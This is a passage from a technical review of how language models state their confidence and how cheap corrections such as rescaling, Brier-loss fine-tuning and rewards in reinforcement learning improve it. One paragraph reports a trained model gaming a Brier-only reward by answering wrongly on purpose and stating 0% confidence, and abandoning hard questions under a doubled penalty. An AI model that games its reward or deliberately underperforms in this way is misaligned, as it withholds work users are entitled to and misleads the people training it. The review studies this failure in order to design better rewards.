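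The evidence favours the line break. Steering there raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the colon worked best in layers 30 to 35, and steering at the token just after the line break had no effect. Moving the line-break activations from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one lowered the stated confidence, although the question and answer stayed the same. Swaps between two high-confidence cases had no such effect.

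Another test used a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking the colon's direct access to the question and answer changed about 10% of the digits, no more than in a control. Blocking its access to the line break changed up to 21%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates its answer automatically, stores the result and retrieves it when asked. They found much the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B and Magistral Small, a reasoning model, although Magistral also spreads the information across its written reasoning.

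The stored score is more than a copy of the answer's token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. This is good evidence that the model isn't stating a number purely out of habit. It doesn't show that the score predicts correctness better than the token probabilities do, since the stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, against 0.75 for the answer's average log-probability.

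### The same number for different answers

An estimate of whether an answer is right should change when the answer does. Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, tested this on Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They sampled 30 answers to each question, placed each one after the question, and read the probabilities the model gave to every point on a confidence scale. For each pair of answers they then measured how far the two sets of probabilities, P and Q, differed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

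$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c P_c \ln\frac{P_c}{M_c} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c Q_c \ln\frac{Q_c}{M_c}, \qquad M_c = \tfrac{1}{2}(P_c + Q_c)$$

The divergence, which is zero when the two are identical, was close to zero for most pairs. Many pairs fell below 0.1, the researchers' cut-off for "similar". A second analysis, which traced attention through the layers, suggested that the stated number depends more on the question than on the answer. Wang and Stengel-Eskin, who gave the example of the actor with two probable birth years, call this fault suggestibility, a tendency to accept a claim because it is in the prompt.

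The divergence test has two weaknesses. Some pairs must be two wrong answers, or two wordings of the same answer, and these should get similar scores. The cut-off is also generous. If a model gives "9" a probability of 90% after one answer and 50% after another, with the rest on "8", the divergence is 0.10. It would be the same if the rest were on "1", because the measure ignores the distance between scores. Comparing the average scores of only right answers and wrong ones would be a better test.

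These results are consistent with the model storing a confidence score. When Kumaran and colleagues replaced the activations of the answer's tokens with averages, Gemma's confidence fell to the lowest level, so the model needs an answer to evaluate. It may still give nearly the same score to any answer that looks plausible.

Seo and colleagues then trained models to make the number depend on the answer. They started with 4,000 trivia questions, kept those the model got right, and paired each right answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model. If μ₊ is the average confidence in the right answer and μ₋ the average confidence in the wrong one, the part of the loss that concerns confidence is

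$$\max\bigl(0,\ \delta_1 - \text{JSD}(P_+, P_-)\bigr) + \max\bigl(0,\ \delta_2 - (\mu_+ - \mu_-)\bigr) + \bigl|1 - (\mu_+ + \mu_-)\bigr|$$

The first term pushes the two sets of probabilities apart, and the second makes sure the right answer gets the higher score. The third makes the two averages sum to 1, so if the right answer averages 90%, the wrong one averages 10%. A further term, the ordinary text-prediction loss on the right answer, is meant to preserve the model's ability to answer questions.

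The next table averages the results over three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B). It also includes ConfTuner, which trains stated confidence with a Brier score. LogiQA is a test of logical reasoning.

| | ECE, untrained | ECE, ADVICE | ECE, ConfTuner | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, ADVICE | AUROC, ConfTuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (used in training) | 0.239 | 0.104 | 0.063 | 0.535 | 0.764 | 0.764 |
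| MMLU | 0.277 | 0.143 | 0.203 | 0.508 | 0.659 | 0.682 |
| LogiQA | 0.482 | 0.235 | 0.239 | 0.512 | 0.583 | 0.630 |

Unlike the reward changes in the previous section, this training greatly improved the ranking of answers. A few thousand trivia questions are unlikely to have taught the models many new facts, so most of the gain probably comes from information they already had. This supports the idea that the models have an estimate but report it badly. Seo and colleagues' claim that overconfidence comes mainly from ignoring the answer is less clear, because ConfTuner never compares two answers to one question and its AUROC is at least as good on all three sets.

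### Ten components that raise the number

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that make its stated confidence too high. They studied two instruction-tuned models with about 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. The researchers measured confidence as the gap between the model's average raw token scores for high numbers (70 to 99) and low numbers (0 to 30).

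Researchers replaced a wrong answer in the prompt with the correct one, changed nothing else, and kept the cases in which the model's confidence dropped sharply. By comparing the two versions, they estimated how much each attention head and MLP block contributed to the original high score. Attention heads move information between tokens, and MLP blocks process the activations at each token separately. The most important components were mostly in the middle and later layers, and were largely the same across three sets of questions. Removing 3,000 connections, under 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the gap between high and low confidence scores.

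A control experiment on Qwen tested what these components respond to. In one example, the model had wrongly said that Henry Feilden, a politician, was an architect. The researchers replaced "architect" with the correct answer, a synonym for the correct answer ("political leader"), a plausible wrong answer ("priest") or an unrelated term ("board game"). Confidence fell by about the same amount each time, between 7.7 and 8.7 on the raw scale. The model seems to have been confident in the answer it had given, whether or not it was true, which resembles the ownership bias found in larger models.

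This conclusion applies only to the cases the researchers selected, which were wrong answers whose confidence fell when the correct answer was inserted. In other cases, inserting the correct answer raised confidence. When the researchers analysed those cases separately, none of the top ten components matched those from the first group. The models therefore do sometimes respond to correct answers, apparently through different components.

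Changing the top ten components improved calibration. The researchers either replaced the components' outputs with an average (ablation) or subtracted part of the direction associated with high confidence (steering). The table gives the ECE for the four cases in which they also tried Platt scaling, which rescales the written numbers using two parameters fitted to labelled answers. PopQA and NQOpen are sets of short factual questions.

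| | No change | Ablation | Best steering | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| Llama, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.088 | 0.036 |
| Llama, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.166 | 0.074 | 0.026 |
| Qwen, NQOpen | 0.555 | 0.374 | 0.103 | 0.016 |

Platt scaling did better than the best steering every time, without changing the model, even though the steering strength was the one that worked best on the same questions. Zhao and colleagues present the interventions as evidence about the mechanism, not as the best way to calibrate a model. They report ECE and Brier scores but no AUROC, so it isn't clear how much the interventions improved the ranking of answers. For Llama on PopQA, ablation had a lower ECE than moderate steering (0.018 against 0.063) but a worse Brier score (0.161 against 0.146). Since the questions were the same, ablation probably made the confidence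 score worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### An accuracy signal that the number doesn't use

Even if the stated number is only weakly related to the truth, the model's activations might contain a better estimate. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for one in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They had each model answer every question 50 times and trained a linear probe to predict the share of right answers. They trained a second probe to predict the confidence the model stated when asked to rate itself without solving the problem. On new questions for the Qwen base model, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy, and the second explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

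Each probe defines a direction in the space of activations. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. For these two probes, it stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Two random directions in a space of d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d, or 0.02 for this model's 3,584 dimensions, so the two probes' directions are almost unrelated. Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity and found them nearly as far apart as random sets. They conclude that the model has the information it needs but doesn't use it when it writes the number.

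Some details weaken that conclusion. The researchers read the activations at the end of the question, before the model had answered, so the accuracy probe estimates how hard the question is for the model and can't tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. The result also depends on how the directions are defined. When the researchers subtracted the average activations of low-confidence cases from those of high-confidence cases, and did the same for accuracy, the cosine between the two directions was as high as 0.26.

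Their correction has two stages:

1. The accuracy probe predicts how often the model will answer the question correctly. The researchers rescale this prediction on separate questions and use it as the target.
2. They steer the model along its confidence direction until the number it writes matches the target, on average. To find the right strength, they try values from −2 to +2 on validation questions and record the average confidence that each produces.

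On competition maths problems, this two-stage method lowered ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. Each final score averages 50 steered replies, so it is not a one-call estimate. The first stage already produces a calibrated score, and the second only steers the model to state it. A developer with access to the activations could use the probe's output directly, but the published comparison doesn't include that option.

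Miao and Ungar also report that calibration suffers when a model solves a problem and rates its confidence in the same response. They call this the reasoning contamination effect and suggest that the model treats signs of effort as signs of competence. When one prompt asked for both, the cosine between the confidence and accuracy directions fell from +0.26 to −0.63, so activations that went with higher stated confidence tended to go with lower accuracy. Steering confidence under this prompt also made the answers worse, so their correction uses a separate pass.

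The experiment doesn't fully support the name, because the combined prompt asks for the number before the solution, and the researchers read the activations before the model had written either. The instruction to solve the problem must therefore have caused the change, not any reasoning. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes a number written before reasoning, which estimates whether the model will solve the problem, from one written afterwards, which estimates whether a particular answer is right. Miao and Ungar studied the first kind and Kumaran and colleagues the second, so their results are compatible.

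### Willingness to stand by an answer

A third explanation is that the number measures how ready the model is to commit to its answer. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), eight models answered questions and stated their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and decided whether to show it to a user or reply "I don't know". The models had not been told about this decision when they gave their confidence.

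Across 46 combinations of model, question set and prompt, stated confidence predicted the decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. The probability of the chosen option showed no such gap. The pattern also held in 15 of 16 combinations that used reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.

Stated confidence can predict a model's decisions better than it predicts correctness and still be an honest but noisy estimate. If a model shows every answer it rates above 80% and withholds the rest, its ratings will predict its decisions perfectly, however poorly they predict correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the option probabilities could account for and tested what was left. In the four models that don't reason before answering, the remainder predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but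 not correctness (0.49).

This shows that something unrelated to the truth affects both the number and the decision. It may not be readiness to commit, since an ordinary error in the model's estimate would give the same result if the error persisted until the model made its decision.

Just after Gemma 4 31B had answered a set of factual questions, a linear probe of its activations could predict its later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, but the correctness of its answers with an AUROC of only 0.66. Combining the option probabilities with two forms of stated confidence predicted correctness about as well. This counts against a hidden estimate, because on these questions the activations contained little information about correctness beyond what the model's outputs provided, at least in a form that a linear probe can read.

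*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites better results for other probes, with AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was near chance. The type of question may explain part of the difference. A maths problem often looks hard, which helps a probe predict failure, but a question about an obscure fact may not look hard.

### Whether reasoning helps

If a model evaluates its answers poorly in a single step, more reasoning might help. Tian and colleagues found no reliable gain from added reasoning in 2023. *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024) used the simplest prompt from that study, with one guess and no reasoning, because it was competitive with the more complex versions. These results predate models trained to reason at length.

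In 2025, Yoon and colleagues introduced a procedure that asks a reasoning model for its confidence only after it has finished reasoning. According to *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the model first writes its reasoning and answer. The program then puts both into a new turn and instructs the model to evaluate the thinking so far and choose one of ten confidence levels. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* cites Yoon and colleagues' work among the evidence that reasoning makes confidence estimates more precise on hard tasks.

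Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, found that DeepSeek R1-32B was regularly overconfident when it answered and then stated its confidence, while semantic entropy over many samples stayed reliable. Forcing the model to reason at length before its final answer made the stated number much more useful, even on simple factual questions. Podolak and Verma suggest that sampling had worked better because it used more computation to explore the possible answers, and that long reasoning does the same within one response. If so, asking for a number would save less computation compared with sampling, since a response that explores as widely as ten samples could need nearly as much.

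They also gave the reasoning alone to a second model, which produced very similar confidence scores. In this setting, the number could therefore be a summary of the doubts and alternatives the model has already written down, without drawing on anything hidden in its activations.

More reasoning doesn't always improve confidence estimates. GPT-5's Brier score was slightly worse at high reasoning effort than at the standard setting, and step-by-step reasoning lowered GPT-3.5's AUROC on school maths. Long reasoning can also lead a model to a wrong answer, and the written text would then support high confidence in that answer.

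### What would tell the explanations apart

The models do evaluate their answers, so the stated number isn't only a habit, but that evaluation often predicts poorly whether an answer is correct. Neither explanation, in its simple form, fits all the evidence. It is still unclear how much better an estimate the models could report, and this probably depends on the kind of question.

A useful test would compare a model's right and wrong answers to the same question, so that differences in difficulty between questions don't affect the result. Suppose a probe of the model's activations is trained on labelled answers and tested on subjects outside its training data. If the probe ranks the answers well and the stated number doesn't, the activations would contain information that the number fails to reflect. If the probe does no better than the number, there may be nothing more to report, though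 a more complex probe might find information that a linear one misses.

A successful probe wouldn't show that the model can use the information the probe finds. To show that, researchers would have to steer the model along the probe's direction and check whether the stated number changes accordingly, or train the model to report its confidence and check whether it matches the probe on new subjects. *When Words Fall Short* (2026) notes recent claims that stated confidence trained by reinforcement learning now beats separately trained estimators. If that holds on the same answers, the model would be able to use nearly all of the information that such estimators find.

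All the work on activations described here used open models with at most 31 billion parameters, and much of it used models a quarter of that size or smaller. Outside researchers can't run probes on the leading closed models, but they can replace a model's answer in the prompt with a different one and check whether the stated number changes, and in which direction. This test takes one short call per answer and some questions with known answers.

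## What cheap corrections achieve

A developer who can't inspect a model's internal estimate can still correct the confidence number the model writes. Some corrections use labelled answers or extra training beforehand and need no extra computation for each new answer. Others add a few tokens, one short call or several calls per answer.

| Correction | Extra cost per answer | Needed beforehand | Calibration | Discrimination |
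|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the stated number | none | labelled answers | better | unchanged |
| Fine-tuning with a Brier loss | none | model weights, labelled answers | better | better |
| Reinforcement learning that scores the number | none, or over 100 tokens of written analysis | model weights, questions with checkable answers | much better | better in most tests |
| Training on the results of ten samples | none | model weights, marked samples | not measured | better in one exploratory test |
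| Weighting the digits by their token probabilities | none | log-probabilities | unknown | slightly better |
| Asking for two guesses instead of one | a few tokens | nothing | often better | sometimes better |
| Presenting the answer as the user's | one short call | nothing | better where scores are too high | unclear |
| Rating rival answers separately | several short calls | nothing | should improve | may improve |

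### Rescaling with labelled answers

Rescaling replaces a model's stated confidence with the accuracy of its past answers at that confidence. Suppose a developer has 500 answers marked right or wrong. The model stated 95% for 300 of them and got 225 right, and it stated 80% for the other 200 and got 90 right. The observed accuracies are 75% and 45%, so a new answer with a stated 95% gets a corrected score of 75%. On those 500 answers, ECE falls from 0.26 to zero.

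A lookup table like this has no entry for 90%, which the model never wrote. Platt scaling fills such gaps with a smooth curve. It converts the stated probability p to a logit, the logarithm of the odds, then adjusts the logit with two fitted parameters and converts it back:

$$p' = \sigma\!\left(a \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

In the example, a = 0.83 and b = −1.36 reproduce both observed accuracies, and a stated 90% becomes 62%. Temperature scaling is the same formula with b = 0 and a = 1/T. It leaves 50% unchanged and never moves a score across 50%, so no temperature can turn the example's 80% into 45%.

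The number of labelled answers limits the precision of any map. An accuracy of 75% has a standard error of 2.5 points when measured on 300 answers and about 10 points when measured on 20.

Rescaling doesn't change AUROC. If the map f is strictly increasing, as Platt scaling is whenever a is positive, then for any right answer with score s⁺ and wrong answer with score s⁻,

$$s^+ > s^- \iff f(s^+) > f(s^-) \qquad\text{and}\qquad s^+ = s^- \iff f(s^+) = f(s^-)$$

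Every pair therefore counts the same as before, so the AUROC in the example is 0.65 with either set of scores. If a model writes 95% after every answer, rescaling can at best make it like Model B from the earlier example, whose scores have a perfect ECE but don't help find the mistakes.

Correcting confidence with a separate map for each subject can change how answers are ranked. If answers given 95% confidence are right 90% of the time in maths but 60% in law, separate maps will rank those maths answers above the law answers they used to tie with. Fitting the maps requires labelled answers in both subjects.

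### Why the number has to become a logit

Software for temperature scaling expects the raw scores a model gives to its options, which commercial services don't show. Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models*, asked Claude 2, Claude 3 Sonnet and Mixtral 8x7B to write a probability for every category in three text-sorting tasks. The tasks had two, six and 60 categories. A developer might pass these written probabilities to the software as if they were raw scores. The software would then apply the softmax, the formula that turns raw scores into probabilities, to numbers that are already probabilities:

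$$q_i = \frac{e^{p_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/T}}$$

With two categories stated as 1 and 0, the top score at T = 1 is e/(e + 1) = 0.731. With 60 categories, it can't exceed 0.044. Taking the logarithm of each stated probability first fixes this. The result is then proportional to p raised to the power 1/T, which returns the original probabilities when T = 1. The next table gives the results for Claude 3 Sonnet with this conversion.

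| | Best temperature | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (2 categories) | 0.64 | 0.052 | 0.010 |
| Emotions (6 categories) | 0.83 | 0.078 | 0.039 |
| Spoken-style requests (60 categories) | 1.67 | 0.111 | 0.078 |

The conversion makes the temperature meaningful, but it didn't always give a lower ECE. In an appendix, Wang, Szarvas and colleagues report that scaling the unconverted probabilities gave an average ECE of 0.026 for Claude 3 Sonnet, against 0.041 with the conversion. Claude 2 showed the same pattern (0.033 against 0.045), while Mixtral was slightly better with the conversion. A very small temperature can undo the flattening that the second softmax causes. The researchers still reject scaling without the conversion, because the best temperature is then below 1 even for an overconfident model, which normally needs a temperature above 1.

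Stated values of 0% and 100% may explain why the shortcut did well. The logarithm of zero is infinite, so the researchers' code adds a billionth to each probability. In a two-way choice, a stated 100% then stays above 99.99% even at a temperature of 1.67, no matter how often such answers are wrong. A developer who uses the conversion could first limit the stated numbers to between 1% and 99%, and should compare both versions on labelled answers not used in the fit.

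### When the questions change

The temperatures in the table differ because Claude 3 Sonnet was too cautious about film reviews and too confident about the 60 kinds of request. In a two-way choice, a temperature of 0.64 turns a stated 90% into 97%, and one of 1.67 turns it into 79%. Wang, Szarvas and colleagues fitted each temperature on the kind of text they tested it on, so they didn't measure how much worse the estimates would be with a temperature fitted on a different kind.

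The results of Michael and colleagues suggest that a correction fitted on one kind of question could have large errors on another. Their models stated almost the same average confidence on logic puzzles and reading questions, although accuracy was 35 percentage points higher on the reading questions, so no single map from stated confidence to accuracy can correct both. A map fitted on easy questions will leave scores too high on hard ones, and the developer won't see this without labelling some of the hard ones.

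### Training a model to write a better number

Training can change the ranking as well as the scale, since it lets the model use information that its earlier confidence estimates didn't reflect. *ConfTuner*, which applies a Brier loss to the probabilities of the confidence tokens, needs about 2,000 answers marked right or wrong. The researchers trained three models on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one source, in about four minutes on four graphics processors. The next table averages the results over four question sets not used in training: school maths, trivia, commonsense reasoning and common misconceptions.

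| | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.226 | 0.125 | 0.568 | 0.658 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.315 | 0.254 | 0.598 | 0.678 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.380 | 0.210 | 0.522 | 0.654 |

Both measures improved for every model, but calibration improved more for some than for others. On HotpotQA itself, Llama's ECE fell from 0.480 to 0.041, while Qwen's fell only from 0.631 to 0.421. The loss is smallest when a model's stated confidence matches its chance of being right, but a short training run may stop well before that point.

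The choice of training questions matters here too. Training Llama on school maths instead of HotpotQA lowered its ECE on maths from 0.128 to 0.075, but raised its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.041 to 0.231. Training also made Llama's answers less accurate on all five question sets, by up to 4.4 points.

Over the five sets, the trained model's stated confidence separated correct from incorrect answers about as well as the untrained Llama's P(True), with average AUROCs of 0.674 and 0.669. The trained model had a much lower ECE (0.108, compared with 0.343 for P(True)), but rescaling could have removed much of that gap. A developer who already has token probabilities and labelled answers may therefore gain little from this training. Its main benefit is that the trained model can output the score as ordinary text.

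*ConfTuner* can also help with a closed model. It trained Llama to score GPT-4o's answers, and Llama's scores had a lower ECE than GPT-4o's own (0.097 against 0.164) and a slightly higher AUROC (0.628 against 0.595). The best AUROC, 0.641, required calling GPT-4o three times for several guesses and averaging the confidence.

ADVICE belongs in the same group of corrections, while activation steering has to be applied again in every run.

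### Rewarding an honest number

Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward takes no account of confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from it. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is y − (q − y)². For an answer that is right with probability p, the expected reward is

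$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[R] &= p - \bigl[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\bigr] \\
&= p - \bigl[(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)\bigr] \\
&= p^2 - (q-p)^2
\end{aligned}$$

The second term is zero only when q = p, so the model scores highest by stating its real chance of being right. Its score is then p², which grows with p, so it also does best to give the answer most likely to be right.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, removing none, one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer each. They compared it with the same model after ordinary reinforcement learning, and with a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge the ordinary model's answers. The last two columns cover six other question sets, including trivia, maths and graduate-level science.

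| | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, unseen tasks | AUROC, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary, with a separate judge | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Brier reward | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Accuracy was about the same with either reward: 62% and 63% on HotpotQA, and 56% and 54% on the unseen tasks. The Brier reward gave the best figures in every column, and its ranking held up on the unseen tasks while the judge's got worse. However, its ECE on those tasks was still large at 0.21. Its Brier score was also 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a model that always wrote "50%".

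Wang, Luo and colleagues saw no such gain in AUROC from a similar reward. Even in the study by Damani and colleagues, training on maths problems gave an AUROC of 0.67 on maths, well below the separate judge's 0.78. HotpotQA could make it easier to learn when to doubt an answer, because missing paragraphs are a visible sign that the answer may be wrong, but that wouldn't explain the good ranking on the unseen tasks.

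Part of the improvement comes from the short analysis of its uncertainty that the trained model writes before the number. The analysis lowers ECE from 0.09 to 0.03 and lengthens the average reply on HotpotQA from 113 tokens to 249. The 136 extra tokens would cost about $0.0016 at Gemini's output price. Asking the ordinary model for the same analysis only lowered its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the gain comes from the reward.

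Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that the weight of the Brier penalty matters. If the reward is the Brier penalty alone, a model that honestly states its probability p of being right earns −p(1 − p) on average. This is zero, the maximum, when the answer is certainly right or certainly wrong, so a model can earn the maximum by answering wrongly on purpose and stating 0%. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with this reward, and its accuracy on easy maths questions was 0.03%, compared with 95% when the reward was correctness alone.

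Adding the reward for correctness but doubling the penalty causes a subtler failure. An honest model then earns p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half, so it earns more by giving up on hard questions. On HotpotQA with paragraphs removed, accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on the easy questions and from 21% to 10% on the hard ones. On a set of difficult maths problems, it fell almost to zero. With the single penalty that Damani and colleagues used, accuracy on all four question sets stayed close to its level under the correctness reward alone.

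A developer can also choose a reward that penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues tested several such rewards, and the model's stated confidence generally moved in the intended direction. But the most cautious reward lowered accuracy on the easier of the difficult maths problems from 53% to 33%.

In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that models trained with a Brier reward still write only a handful of different confidence values, so right and wrong answers often get the same one. Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens in the vocabulary and computes the confidence from their probabilities. It uses the same ratio as P(True), but the two tokens get their meaning from training. Because the ratio varies smoothly, training can adjust it directly instead of rewarding whichever number the model wrote. They report better accuracy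 and calibration on maths and code than with methods that train the written number, but CREDO, like P(True), needs token probabilities. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the written number and the Brier reward, but trains the model to state a confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

### Putting ten samples into one call

Another idea is to sample many answers only during training, and teach the model to state a confidence based on them. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Jon-Paul Cacioli, an independent researcher, tried this with Gemma 3 4B. He sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and set the model's target confidence by how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. He registered the plan, including the conditions for stopping, before he collected the evaluation data.

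Under the plan, training used only the questions where the most common answer was right, so that the model wouldn't learn wrong answers. This left 1,107 questions, nearly all with a target confidence close to 95%. The trained model learned to give high confidence to every answer. On 1,000 new questions, its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. These results met the registered plan's criterion for stopping.

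Cacioli then restored the 893 questions he had removed, which gave the model examples of low confidence, and retrained it. AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets scored 0.501, so the improvement came from the targets and not from the format. The registered plan did not include this second experiment, which used one small model and one training run.

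The model now wrote 5% or 95% almost every time. Answers given 95% were right 77.1% of the time and those given 5% were right 22.3% of the time, so both estimates were too extreme by 17 to 18 points. The simplest rescaling would replace them with 77% and 22%. Accuracy was still 7.5 points lower than before training. A linear probe on the untrained model's activations had reached an AUROC of 0.837 at its best position, so the training left some available information unused. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy also rose by 23 points, but this is hard to interpret because the format of the replies had changed too.

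Cacioli compares the result with an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten samples themselves. That comparison is misleading because his sample score counts how many answers match the reference answer, which is unavailable for a new question. Ordinary consistency measures only whether the samples agree with each other, so it misses errors that the model repeats. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the benefit of real sampling a single call can provide.

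### Rating the rival answers

In DINCO, the method behind Wang and Stengel-Eskin's example of the actor's birth year, the model rates each rival answer separately, and the program divides the original answer's confidence by the total for all the answers. It needs no training. Suppose the model states 90% for its answers to two different questions. If the only rival to one answer gets 5%, that answer's score becomes 0.90/0.95 = 0.95. If the only rival to the other also gets 90%, its score becomes 0.50. Rescaling the original numbers could not separate the two answers, because both started at 90%.

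The ranking should improve because the totals tend to be higher when the model is wrong. In a related test, Damani and colleagues added up a model's confidence in the different answers it had sampled. After training with the Brier reward, the totals clustered around 100% on HotpotQA but still exceeded 100% on unseen tasks. Dividing by the total might therefore help even a model trained with that reward.

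The method saves less than it may appear to. If one call produces the answer, another lists four rivals, and five more rate the candidates, the method takes seven calls, three fewer than drawing ten samples. At the Gemini prices used earlier, the seven calls cost about $0.02 if the model reasons only in the call that produces the answer, and about $0.13 if it reasons for 1,500 tokens in every call. Ten samples cost $0.18. The saving therefore depends on whether the model can rate an answer well without reasoning about it again.

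### Choosing a correction

AUROC is worth measuring before choosing, because it shows whether the scores are only badly scaled or also rank answers poorly. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers, an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.04, which is precise enough to tell a useful ranking from a useless one. Without labelled answers, the developer has to rely on the ranking or on results for similar models.

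- With text-only access and no labelled answers, ask for the number after the answer and try a prompt with two guesses. In the tests of *ConfTuner*, the trained Llama's AUROC was 0.674 when it stated its confidence after the answer and 0.643 when it stated it before. Use the scores to rank answers, not as probabilities. If mistakes are expensive, buy a second sample and combine agreement with the stated number.
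- With text-only access and a few hundred labelled answers, rescale the number separately for each kind of question. If AUROC is close to 0.5, skip the rescaling and spend the money on samples or on rating rival answers.
- With token probabilities, compare P(True) with the digit-weighted number on the same labelled answers, then rescale the better one.
- With access to the weights and about 2,000 labelled answers, fine-tune the model with a Brier loss, and include every kind of question that it will face. To score a closed model's answers, train a small open model the same way.
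- If the model is going through reinforcement learning anyway, add a Brier penalty no larger than the reward for a right answer, and check that accuracy on the hardest questions doesn't fall.
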